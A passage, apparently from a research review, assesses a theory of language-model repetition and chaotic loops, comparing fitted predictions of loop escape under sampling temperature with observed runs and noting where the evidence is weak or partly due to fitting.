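Jones fitted both constants to loops of 16 to 20 steps before he located the edges for loops of 22 to 30 steps. The constants are empirical, but bifurcation theory suggested the inverse-square form, and a description of the printed words alone would not have suggested it.

These successes answer the sceptic's objection for the soft-token loop, but they don't carry over to ordinary text, where tests specified in advance found no effect. In one test, slight steering changed whether the loop was chaotic for 508 of 1,000 prompts. Ordinary sampled answers were 0.36 percentage points more accurate when the loop was labelled chaotic (95 per cent interval −0.36 to 1.08), so there may be no effect.

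For sampled text, the most promising predictions concern escape from repetition loops. Farid used stored logits from greedy runs to calculate how often sampled runs would stay in their loops. In 24 comparisons for each of two models, the calculated and observed shares of runs that stayed differed by at most 0.07. This agreement mainly confirms the calculation, because the softmax determines the probability of staying in a loop from the logits.

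A simpler version is a better test of the theory. It describes each loop by its starting barrier, its final barrier and how quickly the barrier rises, and adds one constant for each model. For runs of 4 to 256 cycles, its estimates of the temperature at which half the runs escape differed from the full calculation by a median of 9 to 25 per cent. But Farid chose each model's constant by searching a grid of values, so the agreement is partly due to fitting. A stricter test would set the constant on one group of loops, record forecasts for another group, and only then sample the texts.
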